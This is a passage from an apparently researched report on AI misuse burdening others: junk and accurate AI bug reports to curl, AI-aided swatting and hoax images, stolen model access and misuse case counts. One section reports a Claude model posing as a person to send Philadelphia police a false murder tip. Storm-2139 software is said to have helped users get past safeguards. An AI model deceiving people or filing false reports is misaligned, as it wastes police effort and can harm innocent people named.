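Stenberg suspected that the rewards explained much of the problem, but the evidence is mixed. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that the number of reports to those projects had stayed about the same or fallen slightly over the same year. After Stenberg spoke at the FOSDEM conference, an audience member said that reports to their project had risen by 600% although it had never paid for any. curl's fame may have made it a more attractive target, though Stenberg left the reason open.

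On 4 February, days after the payments stopped, Stenberg posted that ending them "may not make much difference". He was right about the number of reports, which later doubled. But their quality improved so much within two months that it is hard to isolate the bounty's effect on invalid reports.

The disruption to other bounties may be more lasting. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) suggests that some experienced researchers may retreat to private research and invitation-only bounties. That would reduce junk reports but also exclude talented beginners who are still unknown.

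### When the reports became accurate

Good AI-assisted reports had been arriving for months before the bounty ended. In his weekly email of 19 September 2025, Stenberg wrote that he had received several very accurate reports that week, most of them from one researcher, Joshua Rogers. He had also received some of the worst junk so far, including two demonstrations that did not use curl. In his email of 13 December 2025, he wrote that people had used AI tools to find all three of the vulnerabilities that curl was preparing to publish.

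Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to a Swedish news article quoted by Tsai (2026) in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Most of these fixes were for ordinary bugs. At FOSDEM he said that AI tools had found over 100 bugs that every other method had missed, but that someone knowledgeable still had to decide which findings mattered. In 2025, a report's usefulness depended mainly on whether the sender had checked it.

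When the bounty ended, curl also moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub. Stenberg soon called this a mistake in *curl security moves again* (2026), and curl was back on HackerOne in March. He wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that invented reports almost disappeared from then on.

| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to early January 2024 | 415, or fewer than two a week | 15% |
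| 2025 | About two a week in the first half, three or four by September | Below 5% |
| March to May 2026 | More than one a day by late May | 15–16% in April |
| One batch from Anthropic, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% |

Better models explain this change more convincingly than the end of the bounty does. In an informal poll, maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend, and curl's decision cannot explain it in all of them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models went from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Ending the payments may still have deterred some people who sent in reports on the chance of being paid.

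Accurate reports take more time than false ones because, after the first assessment, the team must also write a patch, find out when the mistake entered the code, and write an advisory for users. The assessment alone took Stenberg and his colleagues from hours to several days in September 2025, when they received only three or four reports a week. At seven reports a week, with 15% valid, they would have about one new vulnerability to fix every week, compared with one a month in the years before 2024.

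On 14 May 2026, a public holiday in Sweden, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours. Stenberg noted in his email of 18 May 2026 that two years earlier this would have been two months' worth. In *The pressure* (2026), he wrote that he was spending almost all his days on security reports and that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time.

### A month without reports, and what followed

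curl accepted no vulnerability reports at all in July 2026. In a post on his blog Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers took holidays and caught up on features they had neglected. One person emailed him a report anyway, and he ignored it. He had promised to go on helping paying customers during the break, but no new company signed up, from which he concluded that commercial users were not worried. They may simply not have noticed.

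He did not know whether attackers had found anything in the meantime, and the break did not reduce the number of undiscovered flaws. According to his email of 16 October 2026, curl published 24 vulnerabilities with its release of 14 October. One of them, found by Anthropic, was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023.

That case is a good argument against ignoring everything made with AI, as some people tell Stenberg to do. He wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that curl had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months, all involving AI to some extent. Under a rule against AI, curl would have discarded all of them, including the one about the serious flaw. He now objects mainly to the reports' length. In its disclosure policy, curl asks people to explain a problem briefly in their own words, much as matplotlib's maintainers want a human to understand any code they accept.

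Stenberg wrote in his email of 24 October 2026 that about ten reports a day had arrived for several days. The team had also begun to receive many more AI-assisted code changes, and it limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time. Since 26 October it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly, so that volunteers can help assess and fix them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg acknowledged that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. He accepted this because flaws of high or critical severity stay private until the team has fixed them.

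The team would have preferred to dismiss the least serious flaws. Many involve combinations of settings that a model has tried but that real programs are unlikely to use. However, each confirmed vulnerability gets an entry in CVE, an international catalogue of known flaws. If curl refuses to list a genuine one, the person who reported it can appeal, and somebody else will list it.

### The 45 findings from Anthropic

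After the serious flaw in October, curl joined OSS Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic uses its models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. On 5 November, an automated email reported 45 vulnerabilities, and the curl team spent days assessing them. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the team confirmed five as low-severity vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report was backwards, and the change it recommended would have created the vulnerability it described.

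Of the 45 findings that the email described as vulnerabilities, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. Part of the gap exists because the team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. The higher standard probably also explains part of why 80% of Anthropic's batch described ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of reports earlier in the year. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

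Curl had asked for the scan and fixed about 30 bugs as a result within two weeks, so this was not misuse. It does show that the burden on maintainers no longer depends on carelessness or greed, because a well-meaning company with good tools can send a volunteer team more accurate findings in one email than the team can handle in a week.

The pressure has eased at times. In an email of 21 November, Stenberg wrote that the team had received eight reports in the past week and confirmed none. More than 200 people have had code accepted in 2026, a record, and many of them use AI to help with fixes, but someone also has to review their work. In his email of 5 December 2026, Stenberg wrote that another 25 findings had come from Anthropic, which the team had postponed until after the release due on 9 December. By then it had 19 vulnerabilities ready to publish. The bounty has not returned, and under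 curl's policy the project "never offers rewards".

### Anthropic's ledger of flaws

The same imbalance appears on a larger scale in Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to find flaws in important software. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck analyzed Anthropic's public records, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports the analysis.

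| Status on 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws Anthropic says it has found | 37,966 |
| Flaws listed individually in its public ledger | 7,349 |
| Listed, but duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Reported to maintainers and not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

The figure of 217 is probably too low. Anthropic (2026) reported on its dashboard the same day that maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had disclosed to 680 projects. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity himself writes that he had traced 442 catalogue entries to Anthropic. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may fix flaws in their own products without those fixes appearing in the ledger.

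The ledger gained 4,613 entries between 8 September and 2 November, so a large share of the maintainers had had less than two months to act. A low number of fixes after so short a time does not prove that maintainers are overwhelmed. Some may have decided that a minor flaw could wait, as Stenberg's team often does.

Even by Anthropic's count, though, about seven in eight of the disclosed flaws were still open. Anthropic has also struggled to check its findings. By October it had found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities, but its staff and contractors had manually reviewed only about 6,000, and it described human capacity as the bottleneck. OSS Scanner partly avoids this problem by sending findings to maintainers who agree to check them themselves. Garrity complains that this shifts the work onto the people Glasswing was supposed to help. The maintainers volunteered, but curl joined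 knowing that other people with similar tools would probably find the same flaws and report them anyway.

### Courts and Donald Knuth's books

Courts also have to read what people send them, but they have more power over the senders than curl's maintainers do. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an airline passenger's injury lawsuit, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them $5,000. Anyone with access to a legal database can check in minutes whether a decision exists. A lawyer who cites an invented one risks their licence and reputation, while a person who reports an invented flaw in curl risks only an account that they can replace in minutes.

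That advantage shrinks when the citation is real but does not support the argument. Someone then has to read the decision, which may run to dozens of pages, and the other side's client usually pays for that time. curl saw a similar change when the reports it received shifted from citing invented functions to exaggerating the consequences of real bugs.

Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, has for decades encouraged readers to report mistakes in his books, and he rewards the first person to find each one with a certificate for $2.56. In November 2026 he temporarily stopped accepting reports because readers using language models could produce them faster than he could check them, according to a short item on Newsroom America. The item's headline suggests that many of the mistakes were real.

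Ending the reward would not have solved Knuth's problem, because nobody sends him corrections for the money. Like the editor of *Clarkesworld* in 2023, he had to turn everyone away, including readers who had found a mistake by reading the book.

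## Fake voices and images that sent out police and stopped trains

Unlike Daniel Stenberg and Donald Knuth, police forces and railway operators can't stop accepting reports for a while, because somebody may die if they ignore a true one. A hoax therefore takes up their time even when they suspect it is false. Since 2022, people have used synthetic voices and generated images in several old kinds of hoax, including bomb threats, invented intruders and false reports of damaged bridges.

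### The Torswats calls

Swatting means making a false report of violence so that armed police go to somebody's address. The name comes from the SWAT teams that American police send to sieges and shootings. TechSpot's *A Telegram channel may be offering swatting-as-a-service* describes two deaths from swatting that came before the best-known case involving a synthetic voice. In 2017 police in Kansas shot Andrew Finch, 28, after a caller invented a hostage situation at his address. Mark Herring, 60, later had a fatal heart attack when teenagers swatted him over his Twitter handle.

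In April 2023 Vice reported on a swatter called Torswats, who sold hoax emergency calls through Telegram. Torswats offered to close a school for $75, or to arrange an "extreme swatting" for $50, in which police would supposedly handcuff the victim and search the house. Torswats had posted at least 35 recordings of calls, and all but two seemed to use a synthetic voice. In one from February 2023, the caller claimed in a panicked male voice to have planted explosives at a high school in Dubuque, Iowa. The school locked down, and police searched it and found nothing. The city's police confirmed that the voice was "automated or synthesized", and the authorities charged a 16-year-old who had allegedly ordered the threats.

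California police arrested Alan Filion, a teenager from Lancaster, on 18 January 2024. The US Department of Justice's charging document, *United States of America v. Alan W. Filion* (2024), lists Torswats among his aliases. He had made more than 375 swatting and threat calls between August 2022 and January 2024, according to the department's *California Teenager Sentenced To 48 Months For Nationwide Swatting Spree*. He pleaded guilty to four counts of making interstate threats, each carrying up to five years in prison, and in February 2025 a judge sentenced him to four years in total.

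Prosecutors described his motives as "profit and recreation". The calls were also harassment, because customers could choose whose home the police were sent to. Officers sometimes entered homes with their weapons drawn and detained the people inside. While officers and dispatchers dealt with his calls, they could not respond to other emergencies. The department did not give a figure for the cost.

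### What the synthetic voice added

Nobody has publicly established that Filion used a generative model. Vice could not tell whether the voice came from an AI tool or another speech program, and the AI Incident Database lists the case without identifying the tool. The voice sounded much the same from call to call, and the caller could answer an operator's questions almost at once. Both are possible with older text-to-speech software if the caller types the replies. The case is therefore well documented as swatting but is only weak evidence of generative AI misuse. The cloned celebrity voices of January 2023 are better evidence, because the company that made the tool acknowledged the misuse.

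The synthetic voice probably didn't much affect the number of calls either. Filion averaged about five a week, which one person could easily make by speaking. In April 2023 Torswats posted a call that he said he had made with his own voice, for the first time "in a long time", and it followed much the same script. The synthetic voice was more useful as a disguise, because Torswats advertised by publishing recordings of his crimes and anyone who knew him might have recognised his real voice.

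Better voice models could make hoax calls harder to spot. In August 2026 the FBI published a list of warning signs, including callers who sound calm or scripted, mispronounce local names, or change their answers when a dispatcher repeats a question. A crude synthetic voice would show several of these signs, but a modern one can sound frightened, and a chatbot could help the caller keep the story consistent. Other signs do not depend on the voice. Swatters often use internet phone numbers that cannot dial 911 directly, so they call a non-emergency line, and nobody else reports the same shooting.

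The FBI also noted that swatters had moved from personal enemies towards schools, hospitals and other public buildings. Its notice does not mention AI voices, so it is not evidence that AI voices have become common. There is slightly more evidence from the University of Washington police, who wrote that more than 250 colleges and 100 high schools had received hoax threats within a year and that some of the calls were computer generated, though they did not say how many.

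### The "homeless man" prank

In the autumn of 2025, a prank spread on TikTok and other social networks. Pranksters used an image generator to add a dishevelled stranger to a photograph of their own home, sent it to a relative with an alarming message, and filmed or posted the reaction. Police departments in Michigan, New York and Wisconsin issued warnings (Najib, 2025, *Police departments issue warnings on AI 'homeless man' prank*). Irish police were sending officers to such hoaxes by early October, according to news reports collected in the OECD's *AI-Generated Home Intruder Prank Causes Emergency Service Disruption in Ireland* (2025).

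The best documented call came from North Bethesda, Maryland, on 8 October 2025. A woman texted her husband that a stranger had pushed his way in when she opened the door, and he immediately called 911. Eight police cars drove there at high speed. The officers found no intruder, and the woman said it was a joke. According to the charging document, which The Banner quotes, she told them she had not expected her husband to take it so seriously.

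The woman's text message prompted the call to police, and sending it required no AI. Police were already on their way when she sent the AI image, which showed a man lying on the couch under a blanket, according to WMAR's *Police*. This order of events suggests that most accounts of the case are wrong to blame the image. The image may have kept her husband frightened for longer, and the trend, which depends on such images, probably gave her the idea.

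Prosecutors charged her with two offences involving false statements. In August 2026 they agreed to drop both if she paid the county police $1,000 within 90 days, according to WCBM's *North Bethesda woman to pay $1K to police after fake home invasion* (2026). If each of the eight police cars carried one officer and the call took an hour, that is $125 per officer-hour. This would probably cover the officers' wages, but it doesn't account for the danger of eight cars speeding through traffic, or of armed officers entering a home where they expect a burglar.

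Evidence for the other calls is thinner and comes from Particle.news summaries. Ten officers and several detectives went to a house in Fountain, Colorado, after a mother reported an intruder she had seen in a picture from her adult daughter, according to *Fountain Police Mobilize After AI 'Homeless Man' Prank Triggers False Burglary Call*. *Police Warn Viral AI 'Homeless Intruder' Prank Is Triggering Real 911 Calls* describes calls in Texas and England, and *TikTok's 'AI Homeless Man' Prank Draws Police Warnings, Teen Charges in Ohio* reports charges against two juveniles.

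| Place | Reported emergency calls | Known response or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| North Bethesda, Maryland | 1 | Eight police cars; two charges, to be dropped for $1,000 |
| Fountain, Colorado | 1 | Ten officers and several detectives |
| Round Rock, Texas | 2 | Police warning |
| Dorset, England | 1 | Police warning |
| Brown County, Ohio | Number not reported | Two juveniles charged |

These add up to five calls, plus the Irish and Ohio incidents. The true number is certainly higher, since police have little reason to announce every false alarm. But the trend had produced hundreds of TikTok posts, so most recipients probably rang the prankster back or looked for themselves before calling the police.

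Even several hundred calls would add little to the work of emergency services. The director of the emergency centre in Montgomery County, which includes North Bethesda, told The Banner that 40% to 50% of its calls are not emergencies. Most of those need only a short conversation, but a report of an intruder in the house takes several officers away from other work.

The prank also differs from swatting because the caller is usually a frightened relative who believes the emergency is real, whereas Filion knew he was lying to the dispatcher. A dispatcher therefore can't detect the prank with questions that would expose a swatter. The prankster may not speak to the police until they arrive, which could make some existing offences hard to apply. Massachusetts, for example, allows up to two and a half years in prison for knowingly sending emergency services to a fake incident, but a prankster can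 argue that they only meant to scare a relative.

Generated images matter when they arrive before the call, as the one in Fountain apparently did, because a picture of a stranger on the recipient's own sofa is more convincing than a text message. Making such a picture used to take some skill with editing software.

### The railway bridge in Lancaster

A magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire, in north-west England, on the night of 3 December 2025. It did no reported damage, but a picture soon appeared on social media showing Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster, with part of its structure broken away. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, learned of the picture at 12:30 a.m. and immediately suspended services over the bridge, according to Misbar (2025). The line reopened by about 2 a.m.

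The stop lasted about an hour and a half and delayed 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). Although it happened in the middle of the night, the delays spread along the line, and Futurism reported that they reached as far as Scotland.

Engineers inspected the bridge and found it intact. This proved that the damage in the picture was fake, but not how it had been faked. GDN Online reported that a BBC journalist also ran the picture through a chatbot, which identified places where it might have been altered. That is weak evidence, because a chatbot can also flag suspicious details in a real photograph.

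Nobody has publicly identified the person who made the picture. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) calls them a prankster, but they could equally have wanted attention or meant to stop the trains. Two weeks later, the law firm CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) said that the picture's origin was still unverified, that people suspected AI, and that no formal investigation had begun. The rail minister, Lord Hendy, called it "AI-generated" in Parliament on 22 December without explaining how he knew. AI is the most likely explanation, given how quickly the picture appeared after the earthquake, though a skilled person could have made it by hand in that time.

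Hendy's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025) suggests that AI may have made less difference than the headlines implied. Network Rail treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. A convincing call about a cracked bridge an hour after an earthquake might also have stopped the trains. But a dispatcher can question a caller and ring them back, whereas people who believe a picture on social media and report it know only what it shows about the bridge.

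### What a false alarm on the railway costs

Network Rail said that the hoax had cost taxpayers money and added to its front-line staff's workload, but gave no figure. As a rough comparison, 13,921 trespass incidents on the railway in 2025/26 caused delays that cost about £85.5 million, or about £6,100 an incident, according to the government figures in Moylan's *Written Question*. The Lancaster hoax may have cost several times that average because it delayed so many services, but this would still be a tiny part of the yearly total for trespass.

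The railway also has to keep responding to pictures like this one, even if nearly all of them are fake. Suppose stopping a line costs £60,000 and a train running onto a broken bridge would cost £60 million in deaths, injuries and damage. Stopping the trains is then worthwhile if more than one report in 1,000 is true. These amounts are invented, but with any realistic amounts the railway should stop trains even when its staff think a picture is probably fake. Training staff to recognise AI images would therefore save little unless they were almost never wrong.

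Faster checks would help more. Hendy said Network Rail already checks reports against information from train drivers, cameras and sensors on structures. A council in Queensland, Australia, had a simpler check when a picture, probably altered with AI, showed one of its bridges collapsed after an earthquake. The council's cameras publish a new image every 30 minutes, so anyone could see that the bridge was still standing, according to AAP's *Shaky claims about 'collapsed' Qld bridge spread after quake*. The user who posted the picture later wrote that a team from China had rebuilt the bridge in four days, which suggests that both posts were jokes.

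A similar hoax appeared in Michigan in November 2026, when somebody circulated a fabricated picture of a bridge collapsing near the city of Wyoming. Dunmire (2026), in *Fake AI image of Wyoming bridge collapsing sparks real concerns among police*, reported that it raised questions about the strain on local police. This is more a worry about future hoaxes than evidence that this one strained the police.

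### A false murder tip in Philadelphia

In a case from October 2026, one of Anthropic's Claude models posed as a person with information about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and sent the city's police a false tip (Viviani, 2026, *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police*). The case involved no fake voice or image. Anthropic and the police both confirmed what happened, so it is certain that an AI model was involved, unlike in the cases of Torswats and the Lancaster picture.

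People have always sent the police false tips, and writing one takes no skill. In this case software submitted the tip, which is new. If a person told the model to submit it, this was an ordinary hoax with an unusual tool. If nobody did, it was a malfunction and not misuse as Marchal and colleagues define it, like the attack on Scott Shambaugh if the agent's operator was telling the truth. Either way, the police have the same work to do. Detectives may spend days on a tip about an old murder, even though it does not send eight cars across a county, and a tip that names an innocent person could do harm long before anyone discovers where it came from.

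## Stolen access to AI models

Every answer from a generative model costs somebody money, because the model runs on expensive computers. Companies usually pay by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. A person who uses a model through someone else's account adds to that customer's bill, whatever they ask for. Unlike the victims of a hoax, who mostly lose time, the customer loses money.

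### Keys, free trials and open servers

Many thefts begin with a leaked key, a long string of characters that software sends with each request so that the provider knows which customer to charge. Anyone who has the key can use the models at that customer's expense. Keys leak when programmers accidentally publish them with their code, or when criminals break into the systems that store them.

People can also steal access by abusing free trials. Many small AI companies pay a larger one, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, for each request their users make, including requests made during a free trial. The small company loses money if one person opens hundreds of accounts.

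Some people also run an open-weight model on their own computer and leave it reachable from the internet. Strangers can then use it while the owner pays for the electricity and equipment.

People who steal access to AI models use it for their own projects or resell it. It also helps hide them, because the provider's records lead to the victim. SiliconANGLE reported that Google suspected a China-linked group of running open-weight models inside other organisations' cloud accounts, where AI companies could not monitor the group's requests.

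### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

In late July 2024 Microsoft found that somebody was using its customers' keys to make prohibited images, and its investigation then showed that the keys were stolen, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025). If the thieves had asked for nothing prohibited, they might have gone unnoticed until a customer queried a bill.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. In February 2025, it named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible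 criminal investigations.

According to Microsoft, some members wrote software that used the stolen keys and helped users get past the safeguards, and others sold access to it, often at several price levels. Their customers made what the complaint calls "thousands of harmful images", including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The stolen keys kept customers' names off the accounts, and demand for forbidden images brought in more buyers. Grok later generated far more sexualised images, and its users did not need stolen access to make them.

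Some customers seem to have wanted only cheap computing. Microsoft accuses four of the seven users in its amended complaint of making abusive images of celebrities. The other three do not appear to have made anything that broke the company's content rules.

Microsoft kept the images out of its court filings and did not name the celebrities, which protects the victims but prevents outsiders from checking the count. The complaint puts the loss above $5,000, the threshold for a claim under the US computer fraud law, but gives no total. An anonymous email to one of Microsoft's lawyers described a service with more than 3,500 users and a possible theft of millions of dollars. Microsoft suspected that members of the group had sent several such emails to blame one another, so the email is weak evidence of the scale.

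The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on, and the filings became public on 10 January 2025. People in the group's online channels responded by posting names, personal details and some photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. In February, Microsoft wrote that it was preparing criminal referrals in the United States and abroad. This is the last confirmed step towards a prosecution.

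Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases through June 2026, mentions the seizure but no arrest, sentence or judgment. The list mentions arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for other groups, so Microsoft would probably have included any in this case. The court ordered the website seized early in the case, without deciding whether the defendants had done what Microsoft alleges.

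Microsoft believes it cut off the group's income. The quarrels among members suggest that the lawsuit at least frightened them, but it did not end the trade in stolen access.

### What a stolen account costs its owner

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November, reports the highest documented losses. LLMJacking is the security industry's word for hijacking somebody's access to a language model. The report draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's business that helps organisations after a break-in. Some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, according to Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*. They included banks, retailers, technology companies and transport firms on several continents. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reported total losses of up to $1 million.

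These figures probably describe unusually bad cases, because an organisation that loses $300 is unlikely to call in Mandiant. They are also the amounts charged, which can exceed the final losses. A provider may cancel part of a fraudulent bill, and it pays less than the list price to run the models.

At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, a $100,000 bill covers 10 billion tokens, or about 7.5 billion words. One person could read only a tiny fraction of that in a day, so a thief who spends this much is either running many automated agents or reselling the access to many people.

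Resold access can be very cheap. According to David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, Google believes that one service with an "unlimited" plan for about $60 a month runs on stolen keys. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard (2026) compared 49 services that resell American models, mainly to customers in mainland China. The cheapest typically charged 97.8% below the official price. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. Lenhard describes this as 13 cents of usage for each dollar spent, but at that price a dollar bought more than $50 of usage.

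A thief who resold $100,000 of stolen usage at a 95% discount would take in at most $5,000, so even a modest criminal business can cause large losses. But a low price does not prove theft, because a reseller may be using up free trials or delivering a weaker model than the one it advertises.

Google also found that the average market price of an AI account doubled in 2026, according to Techzine. Demand may have grown, or providers may have made accounts harder to steal, but we can't tell which from the price alone.

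A strict spending limit would protect the owner of a key better than an alert, since a thief can run up a large bill overnight. But once the thief reached the limit, the owner's service would stop working too.

### "Token fraud" against small companies

Claire Vo single-handedly runs ChatPRD, an AI service for people who plan software products. In *How I fight token fraud as a solo founder*, Vo (2026) estimates that fraud cost her tens of thousands of dollars in a year and took up almost all her engineering effort. People had repeatedly used her free trials and resold her promotional codes. One group used ChatPRD to build maps for the video games Roblox and Fortnite, so she was unknowingly paying for another business's computing.

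A video game map is harmless. The map makers resemble the people who sent machine-written stories to *Clarkesworld* more than they resemble Storm-2139's customers, although they had to deceive Vo to get what they wanted. Vo also responded much as the magazine did, by ending free trials for everyone, including honest customers who wanted to try the product. Willison thought her decision was sad but probably right.

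Over one weekend, Runbear, another small company, lost almost all of the roughly $1,000 in AI credits it had won in a programming competition. A few days earlier, it had stopped asking trial users for a credit card. Its bot detected the abuse but could not act on it. The timing suggests that the card requirement had kept many fraudsters out, though one weekend is weak evidence.

Other companies have ended free trials, according to Fortune (2026). An executive at the payments company Stripe told the magazine that fraudsters use agents to consume a trial's tokens within minutes, before the company offering it can step in. These agents spend someone else's money on work the fraudster wants done, unlike an OpenClaw agent that wastes its owner's money by answering the same emails repeatedly.

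The Stripe executive also described a start-up whose cost of winning each new customer had risen to $500. An invented example shows how a small loss per account can add up to that much and make a free trial unaffordable. Suppose a trial uses $10 of computing and one honest user in five subscribes. Each subscriber then costs $50 in trials. If fraudsters open nine accounts for every honest one, the start-up pays for 50 trials per subscriber instead of five, and the cost rises to $500.

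Estimates of the growth in this kind of fraud vary. Lin and Wang, in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse*, report that Stripe's models detected 6.2 times more abusive trials from November 2025 to February 2026. OECD's *AI Token Theft Surge Causes Financial Harm to Startups* (2026) summarises a statement by Stripe's chief executive, Patrick Collison, that the abuse had doubled in six months. The two figures may measure different things. Detections can also increase because the software improves or more AI companies start using Stripe, even if fraud per company does not increase.

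### Models left open on the internet

The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days examining models that anyone could reach online through Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models. The study covered thousands of deployments, about 30% of them on computers in China and 20% in the United States. In hundreds of cases, somebody had deliberately removed the model's safeguards. Reuters, whose report was carried by Carrier Management, gave no exact totals, so the share of models with safeguards removed can't be calculated reliably.

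The researchers could read the standing instructions of about a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5% of these, or about 2% of all the models they observed, could enable harmful activity. The true share could be higher, because people who use models for harm may be more careful to hide their instructions. The possible harms included harassment, fraud and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material.

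This is better evidence that the people who set up the models abused them than that outsiders stole access. A stranger who uses a model on an open server usually finds the standing instructions already there, so harmful instructions probably came from the owner or from someone who had taken control of the machine. Someone also has to decide to remove the safeguards, whereas a server may be left open through carelessness. The study shows that a good deal of computing power is available to thieves, but not how much they use or what it costs the owners.

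Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne nevertheless told Reuters that people were clearly using this spare capacity, in some cases for crime. Storm-2139 was exposed because it used a service that Microsoft monitored. If it had made the same images on a stranger's open server, they might have gone unnoticed.

### Who supplies the figures

Most of the evidence comes from companies with something to sell.

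| Evidence | Source | What the source sells |
|---|---|---|
| More than $100,000 in charges in a day | Google | Cloud computing, AI models and security services |
| Thousands of harmful images made with stolen keys | Microsoft | Cloud computing, AI models and security services |
| 6.2 times more abusive free trials | Lin and Wang | Stripe's fraud detection |
| Hundreds of open models without safeguards | SentinelOne and Censys | Security products |
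| Tens of thousands of dollars lost in a year | Vo | Her own AI service |
| Almost $1,000 lost in a weekend | Runbear | Its own AI service |

Companies that sell protection benefit when customers are worried, but they have data that nobody else can see. Google and Microsoft also have a reason to play the problem down, because large thefts make their own services look insecure, so their figures for individual cases are fairly believable. Stripe's growth rates deserve more caution, because the company chose what to count and used its own software to count it.

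The coverage also makes the evidence look more varied than it is. Fortune's May article and the OECD's entry both relied on Stripe, and one of Stripe's regional heads wrote Fortune's September commentary, *AI companies must watch out for freeloaders burning tokens for free* (Singh, 2026). All three give one company's view of its own customers. Lenhard, who writes for a firm that works in this field, mentions hearsay from friends about companies losing millions of dollars a day, far more than Google reported.

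Vo and Runbear are more independent because they lost their own money and do not sell fraud protection, but neither has published invoices that outsiders could check. WorkOS, which sells controls on fraudulent sign-ups, was one of the sponsors of Vo's episode and had published an article, *LLM token theft* (WorkOS, 2026), that June. The sponsorship is a reason for some caution, but Vo is unlikely to have ended free trials, which help win customers, over a minor problem.

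Cloud providers' records of refunds for fraudulent charges would measure the total much better, because they would include the many victims who never hired an investigator or spoke to a reporter. They would also show how much of each bill the victim ended up paying.

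## What larger collections of cases show

Refund records could one day show what stolen access costs, but no comparable records exist for harassment, dangerous questions or wasted effort. Researchers therefore count the cases that reach the press, the courts or an AI company's investigators. These counts cover different parts of the problem, and their totals for the same events can differ widely.

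### Google's study of 191 cases

Marchal and colleagues collected media reports of misuse published between January 2023 and March 2024. They used a proprietary tool that gathers posts and articles from millions of sources, including X, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They also searched by hand for articles that combined terms such as "deepfake" or "GPT" with terms such as "harass" or "victim". After they removed duplicates and cases outside their definition, 191 cases remained.

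Two of the researchers read each report independently, noted the tactics it described, and discussed disagreements until they agreed. They also recorded the apparent goal where they could, but call this an "educated guess".

| Apparent goal | Tactics counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion manipulation | 66 | 27% |
| Profit | 51 | 21% |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | 18% |
| Research | 37 | 15% |
| Harassment | 16 | 6% |
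| All others | 34 | 14% |

The leading percentages are shares of 249 recorded uses of tactics, although the researchers describe them as shares of cases. One case could involve several tactics, so a case with three counts three times as much as a case with one.

Harassment looks rare here partly because of how the researchers sorted the cases. They recorded 22 uses of sexual images of adults made without consent, but put only eight under harassment. They put another 11 under profit because someone was selling the images or a service for making them. If all 22 counted as harassment, its share would rise from 6% to 12%. They also put fake recordings that defamed politicians under opinion manipulation, although the politicians may well have felt harassed. In the harassment cases that involved sexual images, all the victims were female, and many were high school students whose classmates were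 bullying them.

Most cases needed little technical skill. Nearly nine in ten involved people using a model's ordinary functions, and the researchers found only two attacks on AI systems outside research. One aimed to stop companies from training on artists' work without permission, and the other gave users an uncensored chatbot. The nine-in-ten figure is only a rough measure of skill, since a fraudster can use an ordinary function cleverly. In one case, criminals impersonated several of a finance worker's colleagues on a video call and got him to transfer $25 million.

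The study had no category for people who asked a chatbot for dangerous information. Only seven of the 249 tactics were used for terrorism, extremism or cyberattacks. That count is weak evidence of how often people ask for such information, because reporters rarely learn of these requests before an attack. Cases of wasted effort appear mostly in the profit category, which includes people who mass-produced poor books and articles to sell online.

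Marchal and colleagues call their results a snapshot. They finished collecting cases almost two years before Grok's users flooded X with sexualised images and before OpenClaw agents began posting online.

### Newer counts from incident databases

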